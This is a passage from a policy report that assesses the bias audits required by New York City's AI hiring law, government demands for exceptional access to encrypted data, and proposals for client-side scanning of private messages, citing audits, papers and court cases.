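Local Law 144 shows these problems in practice, because researchers and state auditors have collected data on it. The law bars employers in New York City from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

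The audit is simple arithmetic. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. Its supporters expected applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to switch to fairer ones.

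*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, describes the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, most of them chosen because they hired Cornell University graduates, and spent up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had done both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

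The other 95 percent may not have broken the law. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers to check their findings, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

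Employers also had a financial reason to withhold audit results. The city can fine a violator up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could cost far more by giving evidence to federal regulators or a rejected applicant's lawyer. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The employers the students checked published 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld low ratios, but we would expect this pattern if they did.

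The published figures may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. They warn that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule once one accounts for applicants whose race or sex was not recorded. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 50 applicants who left the race question blank, and all 50 were Black, the true ratio would be 0.56. Pooling results across different jobs can also hide problems. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

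The ratio is also a proxy, and tuning software strictly to reach 80 percent can create a different problem. Guha and colleagues note that such software starts to resemble a hiring quota, which has long been suspect under American discrimination law.

#### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their test calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's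 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had taken its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. So its check could not have found a company that had published no audit.

People disagree about how much of this is due to the law itself. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement but the department rarely tried it. If the auditors are right, the city can fix a large part of the problem without amending the law. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look for violators beyond those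 it hears about through complaints, saying that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. But most complaints were not reaching the department, so it would have had trouble seeing such evidence.

The city may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and it advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More staff would improve the review of posted audits, but an employer could still decide that its tool is out of scope unless the department starts to question those decisions.

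Local Law 144, as the city enforced it until mid-2025, was possible to obey but unlikely to help. There is strong evidence that few audits were published and that people did little with them. There is no evidence on whether hiring became fairer or less fair, because there were so few published audits and nobody collected them centrally.

### In defence of weak rules

People may still learn something from a weak rule. Wright and colleagues criticise Local Law 144 but conclude that it was taking useful first steps. It created a market for auditors and made some employers ask what their software does. One employer told them that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Without the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues would have had nothing to analyse.

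These benefits are real, but they depend on how the law is drafted. The city could have required employers to file every audit in one public database, in one format, and defined the covered tools by what they do. This would have required little more of employers, and after two years researchers could have identified which tools treated applicants worst. Both research teams recommend similar changes. Anyone who defends a weak rule as an experiment should be able to say what it will measure and who will read the results. Reducing the use of automated tools in New York may also not help applicants, since human recruiters discriminate too and no law requires employers to publish ratios for those recruiters' decisions.

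A more political defence of weak rules is that strong ones rarely pass. Companies resist costly duties and accept cheap ones, so an advocate who insists on the best rule may end up with none. Guha and colleagues set this issue aside but concede that real laws often reflect it. For example, if a weak bill would stop 7 percent of a harm and has a 90 percent chance of passing, it stops 6.3 percent on average. A strong bill that would stop 40 percent but has a 10 percent chance of passing stops 4 percent on average, so the advocate is right to back the weak one.

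The calculation changes if a weak law makes a strong one less likely later, because legislators think they have dealt with the subject or because companies have built their compliance departments around the easy version. Nobody has good figures for that. Local Law 144 gives some reason to worry. Gerchick and colleagues cite research tracing its definition of covered tools partly to industry lobbying, and that definition lets employers decide that the law doesn't apply to them. A security duty can be an exception to the pattern, both useful and fairly easy to pass, because companies have their own reasons to protect their model weights from thieves. The chance that a bill passes is separate from what it would do once passed, and an advocate who settles for 7 percent should say so.

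### The whole test

The procedure below assesses whether anyone can comply with a requirement and whether compliance would help. Most of the steps come from other authors, credited in each step, but combining them into one procedure is original to this report.

1. Rewrite the requirement as one sentence that fixes who must do what, in how many cases, to what standard, against which adversary and by when. This step has no particular author, though engineers do much the same when they write a specification.
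2. Look for anything that would prevent compliance, whether a proof, a conflict between conditions, missing information or the lack of a method, and keep high cost separate. The question of technical feasibility comes from Guha and colleagues. Rao's work on explanations helps with proofs, and Ansari's readiness grades help with missing methods. If nobody can comply, the requirement is impossible as written, and the remaining steps must wait for new wording.
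3. Check that the responsible agency has the powers, staff and standards to do its part. Guha and colleagues call this institutional feasibility.
4. Name the harm and estimate what share of it comes from people or companies the rule covers, allowing for those who will move out of its reach. Guha and colleagues treat a poor match here as "regulatory mismatch", a phrase they take from the former Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer.
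5. Estimate how many of those covered will comply, and ask whether an outsider could tell. The second part comes from Wright and colleagues.
6. Estimate how well the measure works against people trying to defeat it. If it relies on detection, use the real frequency of the harm to calculate how many alarms would be false. The formula is Bayes' theorem, which is in any statistics textbook.
7. Find out who receives the results and what they will do with them. The Comptroller's test calls are a good model, because they checked the system by using it.
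8. Multiply the shares from steps 4 to 7, and treat the answer as a rough size. Then ask what the rule measures in place of the harm, and what would make that measure stop working. This last question comes from LawAI.
9. Weigh the harm prevented, and any evidence the rule would produce, against its costs and side effects, as Guha and colleagues advise. Give a dated verdict on that wording, and if it is a bad one, look for the smallest change that would improve it.

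## Police access to encrypted data

Police and intelligence agencies have asked for more than thirty years for a way to read encrypted data when a judge allows it. Engineers call this exceptional access, and critics call it a backdoor. Engineers have built several such systems, but most cryptographers say that what governments ask for is impossible, because governments usually also require that everyone else stay as secure as before.

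Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Many online services hold a key to their customers' data, so police can get the data by serving a warrant on the company. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. The company cannot read the data it carries, so a warrant gets the police little more than a record of who contacted whom.

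### How exceptional access would work

Suppose Ana sends Ben a photo through an end-to-end encrypted app. Her phone makes a fresh key, scrambles the photo with it, and then scrambles that key so that only Ben's private key can recover it. To let the police see the photo, a designer has to give someone other than Ana and Ben access to one of these keys.

In *key escrow*, Ben's phone deposits a copy of his private key with an agency or a trusted company, and police with a warrant can collect it. Nearly all the deposited keys belong to people the police will never investigate, and a thief who copies them can read everyone's messages. Splitting each key between two institutions means a thief has to steal from both, but both then have to answer genuine requests quickly, at all hours, from every police force with access.

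With an *extra recipient*, Ana's phone scrambles the small key twice, once with Ben's key and once with a key that the authorities hold. There is no store of deposited keys to steal, but the one police key opens every message. A foreign intelligence service that had recorded the traffic for years could read all of it once it stole that key. In another version, the company secretly adds a police officer to a conversation as one more member. An attacker would then target the company's directory, which tells Ana's phone which keys belong to Ben.

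A *provider-held recovery key* is the most familiar design, because it helps customers who forget their passwords. Attackers can target the key servers and the employees who answer police requests. Bloomberg reported that in 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' details to hackers posing as police officers. Any government with power over the provider, including one that jails journalists, can demand the same help.

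Authorised people can misuse access too. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency (NSA) reported to the Senate a dozen confirmed cases in ten years in which employees had misused the agency's surveillance powers, in several cases to spy on their partners.

### The Clipper chip

The US government tried key escrow in 1993. The NSA designed an encryption chip for telephones, called Clipper, and the government planned to keep half of each chip's key at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and half at the Treasury. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government hoped its own purchases would make it a standard.

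At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the chip's serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the chip's escrowed key) and a 16-bit checksum. Police who recorded the call could read the serial number, fetch the two halves of the chip's key and decrypt the call's key. The receiving chip used the checksum to confirm that the field was genuine, and refused to decrypt the call if the check failed.

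Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the checksum was too short. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 values, so a user could feed random fields to a chip until one passed. The prototype card Blaze tested took about 38 milliseconds per attempt, so a forgery would take about 42 minutes on average. The other phone would accept the forged field, but police would find nothing useful in it, so the user would get the NSA's strong encryption without giving police access.

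A forty-two-minute wait is too long before a phone call but bearable for a stored file, and a longer checksum would have fixed the flaw. It threatened police access, not the privacy of law-abiding users. It still badly damaged the case for the chip, because the NSA's own specialists had missed it and the secrecy of the design had kept outsiders from checking. The NSA replied, correctly, that anyone who wanted to evade the police would probably choose something simpler, but this did little to help. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the plan had failed by 1996. Opponents of mandatory off switches for AI models still cite the episode.

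### What the cryptographers objected to

When American and British officials revived the demand two decades later, fifteen specialists, including Blaze, raised three technical objections in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). First, modern apps delete each key soon after use, so someone who steals a phone today cannot decrypt traffic recorded last month. Police access would require somebody to keep a key that can. Second, providing access makes software more complicated, and security flaws often arise where complicated parts meet. Third, the stored keys would attract the most capable attackers.

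They also asked which governments would qualify for access. If a British company's app has users in China, must the company give the Chinese police access? Officials could limit access to trusted countries, but a company that has built the tool can no longer tell other governments that it is unable to help.

The 2015 paper lists dangers without measuring them, partly because the officials had not published a design to measure. A committee of the US National Academies tried to make the argument more concrete in *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). It took no position on whether governments should require access, and instead offered eight questions to ask of any proposal:

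- Would it give investigators readable data at the scale, speed and reliability they want?
- How would it affect the security of the data or devices concerned, and cybersecurity more broadly?
- How would it affect the privacy, civil liberties and human rights of the people and groups it targets?
- What would it do to commerce, competitiveness and innovation?
- What would it cost, and who would pay?
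- Does it fit existing law and other government priorities?
- How would other countries affect it, and how would it affect them?
- Could anyone evaluate and oversee it effectively once it was running?

These questions overlap with the nine-step test but concern degree, so a proposal can do well on one question and badly on another. Steven Bellovin, Blaze and three other cryptographers soon applied them to a design by Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect. The design covered only phones that the police had seized. Each phone would store its passcode, encrypted so that only the manufacturer could recover it. Police with a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it and send it back. Using the passcode would permanently freeze the phone, so that its owner would notice.

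This is about the most cautious design anyone has published, since nobody can use it for remote mass surveillance. But Eran Tromer, a computer scientist, pointed out that a criminal could let the police seize a doctored phone that displayed the encrypted passcode of somebody else's phone. The police would then obtain the victim's passcode and type it into a device the criminal controlled. A designer could try to fix that too, but each fix adds the kind of complexity that the 2015 paper warned about.

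### The silent participant

The most detailed proposal from a government came from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical directors at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), they suggested having the provider silently add a police officer to a chat or call. The conversation would still be end-to-end encrypted, but the officer would also receive it. They compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone wires.

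They accepted in their principles that investigators cannot expect access every time, that access should not change the trust between a provider and its users, and that transparency is essential.

In May 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, replied in an open letter that the plan broke the principle about trust. Apps tell users when someone joins a group or when a contact's key changes. The provider would have to suppress those notices, so the app would mislead its users. A hacker or dishonest employee who gained access to the same function could join any conversation unseen.

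Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, added that GCHQ wanted to use a known weakness that providers were already working to close, and predicted that the proposal would speed up that work. Providers did control the directories in 2018, as Levy and Robinson said, but in 2023 WhatsApp and Apple both introduced automatic checks for false keys from the directory. These checks would now reveal a silent participant unless the provider disabled them, so the proposal would do more harm to security today than in 2018.

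### The British notices to Apple

The United Kingdom then took a different route with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the home secretary give a company a *technical capability notice*. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice authorises no surveillance by itself. It requires the company to stay able to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing encryption that the company applied. The company may not reveal that the notice exists.

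The home secretary gave Apple such a notice in January 2025, and the *Washington Post* revealed it in February. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting. By default, Apple's data centres hold the keys to iCloud data. With the setting on, the keys to backups, photos, notes and most other data stay on the user's devices, although Apple still holds the keys to mail, contacts and calendars, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

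Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports, from court papers, that the notice covered iCloud users worldwide and required Apple to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable". This feasibility clause leaves open what Apple had to do about keys it never held. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain instead of building a way in, and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

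The demand's worldwide reach caused trouble with the United States. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* notes that a data-sharing agreement between the two countries bars each from targeting the other's citizens and does not require providers to be able to decrypt data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported on 1 October that the government had issued a new notice in September. *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a case page by Privacy International, one of the groups that brought a parallel claim, says the new notice covered only "British users". On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of "a change in circumstances", without deciding whether such notices are lawful.

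Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. The government argued that even confirming that the notice existed would damage national security. On 19 November the judges rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received the notice. By then, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), newspapers had cited officials on the subject more than once, and Apple had obtained permission to brief the American vice president.

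The judges did not publish what the notice demands. It appears from the judgment that Apple must at least keep access to its users' data in decrypted form, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and one issue is whether the Act lets ministers control which security features a company offers at all. New users in Britain still cannot turn the setting on. Apple has told existing users that they will have to turn it off themselves, but as of 19 November it had set no deadline.

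### The EU's roadmap

The European Union has not ordered anyone to provide access. In April 2025 the Commission announced a "Technology Roadmap on encryption" to identify ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully while safeguarding cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The plan it published that June set a deadline of mid-2026 and contained no sign of a law requiring companies to break encryption, according to *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

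Security specialists were doubtful from the start. CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, passed on a colleague's description of the plan as a roadmap for developing a square that is also round. EDRi's *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a seat on the table* (2025) reports that 39 organisations and 43 experts asked to take part so that scientific evidence would be considered. EFF joined a letter against the plan, arguing that no form of lawful access to end-to-end encrypted messages preserves security and privacy.

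The European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* sets out the task of a group of up to 15 members, with seats for Europol and the EU's cybersecurity and data-protection bodies. It uses the phrase "without undermining cybersecurity" six times. But the group must also examine the risks of each technology, including those from hostile states, and consider how to "mitigate" them. An instruction to mitigate risks makes sense only if some added risk is tolerable. The group's remit also covers digital forensics and remote data collection, which can yield evidence without any change to the encrypted apps.

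The group first met in December 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Access to data for effective law enforcement* (2026) lists its results as due in the last quarter of 2026. According to the same note, Europol's new decryption platform is not expected before 2030. CENTR's *EU Policy Update June 2026* (2026) reports that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency until the end of December, supports the wider access plan.

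The Swedish Delegation's *Non-paper on Lawful Access to Data for Law Enforcement* (2026), which reached national delegations in June 2026, sets out what Sweden wants from the roadmap. It calls for "lawful access by design", under which an EU law would oblige messaging services to give police readable data on a judge's authorisation, "while at the same time not weakening cybersecurity". Sweden's armed forces warned in 2025 that a similar domestic proposal could not work without creating weaknesses that others might exploit.

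*Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026), a survey of 26,453 people by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, reports that 77 percent considered encryption of their private messages very or fairly important. It found that 62 percent worried about criminals reading their messages without permission, and 37 percent about the police doing so. Worry about the police was lowest in Sweden, at 11 percent, which may help explain why the Swedish government is comfortable leading the campaign. The survey did not ask whether people would accept weaker encryption in exchange for more solved crimes.

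### Which demands are impossible

The demand can be written in three ways, each stricter than the one before:

1. A provider must hand over a named customer's data in readable form when a judge orders it.
2. A provider must do this and also offer end-to-end encryption.
3. A provider must do this without making any other user less secure.

Companies can meet the simplest demand, which is to give police a user's data, and Apple already does so for iCloud accounts with default settings. The demand becomes contradictory if the data must also be end-to-end encrypted. Under the usual definition, only the ends can decrypt the data, but a provider that can produce it has some way to get a key. Levy and Robinson avoided the contradiction by counting the police officer as one of the ends, which fits the wording of the definition but defeats people's reason for wanting the encryption.

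The strictest demand needs a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker reads a given user's data in a year by ordinary means, such as a stolen password, and let *q* be the chance that an attacker gets it through the access system. If the two are independent, the user's total risk is

*p* + *q* − *pq*

This is larger than *p* whenever *q* is above zero and *p* is below one. So access leaves everyone exactly as secure as before only if the access system never fails, including its software, keys and operators. No one knows how to build such a system, and there is little reason to think anyone will. Read literally, the Swedish wording is impossible to satisfy because its conditions conflict.

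A milder wording, such as "without a significant loss of security", would remove the contradiction. The dispute would then be over the size of *q*, which nobody can calculate in advance for a system that doesn't exist. The obstacle would be the lack of a known method. Cryptographers are confident on this point because public designs have repeatedly turned out to have holes, although no theorem rules out a better one. CERT.at similarly complained that the EU experts whose work led to the roadmap offered no concrete solutions and hoped for a magic bullet.

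### The case for accepting the risk

Governments can make a better argument by admitting that access adds risk than by denying it. They can argue that the added risk is small next to the harm from crimes that police cannot solve. Suppose an app has ten million users, *p* is 2 percent and *q* is 0.1 percent. Ordinary attacks would then hit about 200,000 people a year, and the access system would add about 9,800 more on average. Victims of child abuse, extortion and murder have interests too, and a legislature might reasonably decide that solving more of those crimes justifies raising the risk of hacking by about one-twentieth.

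*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who compared police access to encrypted data with physical searches. Judges can authorise police to enter a home or open a parcel, and the spokesperson said that "the online world is no different". On this view, elected governments and judges, rather than technology companies, should decide whether police get access.

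The British notice is a favourable case for this argument because provider-held keys are already common. Apple's default settings use them, as do most email services, and their users are not outraged. Companies also guard other secrets that are just as dangerous. A thief with Apple's key for signing software updates could in principle install spyware on a great many iPhones, but Apple has kept that key safe for years. Ozzie argued that an access key could be kept in the same kind of vault.

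These points have some force, but the averages don't show that the harm would come all at once. On the invented figures, there would be no breach in 999 years out of 1,000, but in the other year an attacker would obtain the data of all ten million users, including ministers and witnesses. The company would also have to use an access key every day to answer police requests, whereas it takes a signing key out of the vault only to release software. Finally, the notice took away the option of choosing something stronger, which customers who accept the default otherwise have.

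Keys held by providers have also been stolen. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. Microsoft has some of the best security staff in the world, yet a government review found that the intrusion was preventable.

### When intruders use the wiretap

Telephone companies have had to build in exceptional access for decades, so their record is evidence about *q*. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on dormant wiretapping software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. The company had not ordered the interception feature, which came with a software upgrade.

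The United States has required carriers to keep their networks open to court-ordered wiretaps since 1994. In late 2024 the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American carriers. The hackers had stolen call records and copied some of the information the carriers had gathered for law enforcement under court orders. Beijing could use that information to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching. In December the cybersecurity agency advised officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications.

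The Greek case is the stronger evidence, because the intruders used the interception software itself. In the American case, the hackers seem to have entered through ordinary weaknesses in old networks and found the wiretap material once inside. A modern system with good hardware and few operators could be safer than either. Still, large companies ran both systems under legal supervision, and an access system for iCloud or WhatsApp would hold far more than phone calls.

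### Whether suspects would move

Even safe access is of little use if the people it targets switch to another service. In the same 2018 essay, as Martin recalls, the GCHQ officials argued that the details of any scheme would probably become public and that criminals would not simply switch. Many suspects are careless or in a hurry and use whatever came with the phone. Fraudsters also have to use the apps their victims use.

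Organised criminals have behaved differently. Tens of thousands of people bought phones from EncroChat, a firm that sold encrypted handsets for thousands of pounds a year, before French and Dutch police broke into the network in 2020. Europol reported that many of the customers then moved to a rival called Sky ECC, which police also broke into. By 2023 the EncroChat operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests around the world. These customers were willing to pay and to switch providers, and they can now get strong end-to-end encryption for free because the code is public. Police broke into EncroChat without a law obliging the firm to help.

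Hacking suspects' devices or networks also puts the public at risk. To keep their tools working, police may hide a software flaw that the maker would otherwise fix, and criminals may find the same flaw. But such flaws already exist, whereas an access system adds a new one, and each hack takes effort, which discourages police from hacking everybody. Hacking may be the only method that works against suspects who move to foreign or open-source software.

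The British notice is also weak because it helps police only with people who would have turned on Advanced Data Protection. Police could already get warrants for iCloud accounts with default settings. People willing to change a setting to protect their data can easily take another step, such as keeping backups at home or using a different storage service. Those who turned the setting on before February 2025 still have it. The notice would matter far more if Apple made the setting the default, because careless suspects would then be protected too, and preventing that change may be much of the notice's purpose.

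As of December 2026, the British demand, as far as outsiders know its terms, is possible to meet but unlikely to help much, and it deprives Apple's British customers of a useful protection. The evidence is thin because the government has kept its case secret, contrary to the GCHQ officials' principle of transparency. It could strengthen that case by publishing how many warrants for iCloud data produced unreadable data between January 2023, when the setting reached Britain, and February 2025, when Apple withdrew it. For the EU, the smallest useful change to the Swedish wording would be to drop the promise that nobody's security will suffer, limit the duty to data for which a provider already holds keys, and leave police to seek other data through forensics and supervised hacking.

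## Scanning private messages before they are encrypted

Client-side scanning lets a provider search encrypted conversations without holding a key. Software on the sender's phone checks each message before the phone encrypts it, and can warn the sender, block the message or report it. British and EU legislators have considered this scanning mainly as a way to find child sexual abuse images, which a provider cannot look for on its servers if it cannot read the messages.

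### How a phone checks a message

*Known-image matching* compares photos with a list of pictures that analysts at child-protection bodies have confirmed show abuse. Software reduces each listed picture to a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that barely changes when somebody resizes or compresses the picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known system, turns each picture into 144 numbers. When someone attaches a photo to a message, their phone computes its fingerprint and measures its distance from each fingerprint on the list. If none is within a set distance, the phone encrypts the photo and sends it. If one is, the phone might send a copy of the photo to a moderator.

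Matching finds only pictures already confirmed as abuse. To find new pictures, or grooming (an adult befriending a child online in order to abuse them), developers train a classifier on labelled examples. The classifier gives each picture or conversation a score, and the provider chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A grooming classifier might react when someone asks a child's age, then whether the parents are home, then whether the chat can move to another app, but a cousin planning a visit might ask the same questions.

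In both cases only Ana and Ben hold the keys, so a provider can scan messages and still offer end-to-end encryption in the usual sense.

Critics say this meets the definition of encryption but defeats its purpose, which is to keep outsiders from learning anything about what people write. If the scanner reports its results, outsiders learn whether each message set off an alarm and see the full content of those that did. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security specialists called this bulk interception, spread across everybody's devices.

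The objection is much weaker if the scanner reports to nobody. Apple's Communication Safety feature, for example, blurs nude pictures on children's devices without alerting Apple. A commenter in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) points out that this feature protects children from nudity, whereas the EU's plans were about catching adults.

### How often scanners are wrong

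The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. WhatsApp said in 2017 that its users sent 4.5 billion photos a day, and the number is surely higher now. At the 2017 volume, PhotoDNA would flag an innocent photo at most about once every eleven days. Apple reported three false matches in 100 million pictures for NeuralHash, the matcher it planned in 2021 to use on photos being uploaded to iCloud. That rate would produce 135 false matches a day on WhatsApp at the 2017 volume. Apple intended to act only after about 30 matches on one account, and estimated that it would then wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

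Classifiers do far worse at this scale. The same impact assessment reports that a classifier from Thorn, an American child-protection group, could find 80 percent of the abuse images in a test set while 99.9 percent of its flags were right. The 99.9 percent figure depends on the share of abuse images in the test set. If half the images showed abuse, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08 percent of the innocent ones. At that rate, if one WhatsApp photo in a million showed abuse, or 4,500 a day, the classifier would catch 3,600 of them and wrongly flag 3.6 million other photos. Only about one flag in a thousand would be right.

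Microsoft told the Commission that reviewers cleared about 12 of every 100 conversations its grooming detection tool flagged. That is a good result, but reviewers had to read the conversations to get it. WhatsApp carries about 100 billion messages a day, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a million would send moderators 100,000 innocent messages daily.

Providers already report suspected abuse material on unencrypted services to the police. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Irish police received 4,192 of these reports in 2020 and confirmed 852 as abuse material. Germany's federal police found that about 48 percent of the reports they received in 2024 described nothing criminal under German law. The reports come from a mix of matches, classifier alarms and user complaints, so these figures do not measure the accuracy of any one tool. Even a correct match can be a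 useless lead, and a mistaken report can harm an innocent person. In 2021 Google closed the account of a San Francisco father who had photographed his son's infection for a doctor, and kept it closed after the police cleared him.

### The case for scanning, and against it

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the GCHQ officials behind the "silent participant", discussed scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), which they wrote in a personal capacity. They divided online child abuse into kinds of offence and asked which technique suited each. They favoured matching known images on the device, and suggested that child-protection groups in several countries should have to approve every entry in the list of images, so that no single government could add a political leaflet. For grooming, they suggested a language model that runs on the child's phone, warns the child and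 encourages them to report the conversation. They concluded that they saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be done safely in many situations, though they said it needed more work.

Child-protection bodies also say that encryption hides crimes that providers used to find. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that traces abuse images and has them removed, told the regulator Ofcom that end-to-end encryption helps perpetrators spread such images. NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, the first full year after Meta began encrypting Messenger by default. Part of the drop came from a new practice of bundling duplicate reports.

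The earlier numbers are good evidence that many people who share this material do not try to evade scanning. Facebook said that it scanned Messenger, and still reported millions of images a year. But when Facebook studied its reports from two months of 2020, copies of six videos made up more than half of the material. It also examined 150 accounts and judged that the users of over three-quarters of them had shared the images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage. Blocking those copies would spare the children in them further exposure, but the reports would lead police to fewer abusers than one might expect from the totals.

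*Bugs in Our Pockets* predicts that determined offenders would get round the scanner. Detection software on a server can stay secret, but offenders would have the scanner on their own phones and could test pictures against it until one passed. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye showed in 2022 that they could alter more than 99.9 percent of images enough to escape matching while keeping the content recognisable. They estimated that loosening the match to catch altered copies would flag over a billion images a day. An offender can also encrypt a file with another program before attaching it, so that the scanner cannot read its contents.

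Attackers can cause false alarms too. Within weeks of Apple's 2021 announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software, and others produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. It abandoned the plan in December 2022 and later explained that scanning could give data thieves new openings and start a slippery slope.

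The harder problem is that scanning could be extended to other content. The same software can match a photo of a protest as easily as one of abuse, and users cannot tell from a list of fingerprints which images it covers. Levy and Robinson's international list would make secret additions difficult, but it would not stop a parliament from openly ordering a second list. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the country, and the large apps operate in nearly all of them.

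### Britain's feasibility gate

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom issue a Technology Notice ordering a service to use *accredited technology* against child abuse content, in private messages as well as public posts. WhatsApp and Signal had said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption. On 6 September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice "only where technically feasible" and where the technology had been accredited. Signal's president welcomed this as a victory, while the government said its policy had not changed.

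The government was closer to the truth. As Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 1-3* (2026) explains (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse), the Act does not require Ofcom to consider technical feasibility. Ofcom has merely said in its guidance that it will. The conditions the Act does contain work as a series of steps:

1. The Secretary of State approves minimum standards of accuracy, on Ofcom's advice.
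2. Ofcom, or someone it appoints, accredits a product that meets them.
3. Ofcom obtains a report on the particular service from a skilled person and sends the provider a warning, which the provider can answer.
4. Ofcom decides that a notice is necessary and proportionate, after weighing matters such as privacy, free expression and less intrusive measures.

Ofcom, rather than an independent technical body, therefore decides both whether a product is accurate enough and whether an encrypted service could use it. A notice also requires the provider to make any changes to its service that the technology needs to work effectively, and it can last up to three years. Ofcom can also act when no accredited product exists by ordering a provider to make "best endeavours" to develop or find one, which makes the rule technology-forcing.

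The accuracy test does not settle the question about encryption. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) leaves the risks of using a tool on an encrypted service to the later decision on a notice. Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn, academics who answered Ofcom's consultation, asked it to explain what feasibility means for an encrypted service. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) argues that notices would in effect end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in the United Kingdom, in breach of the European Convention on Human Rights.

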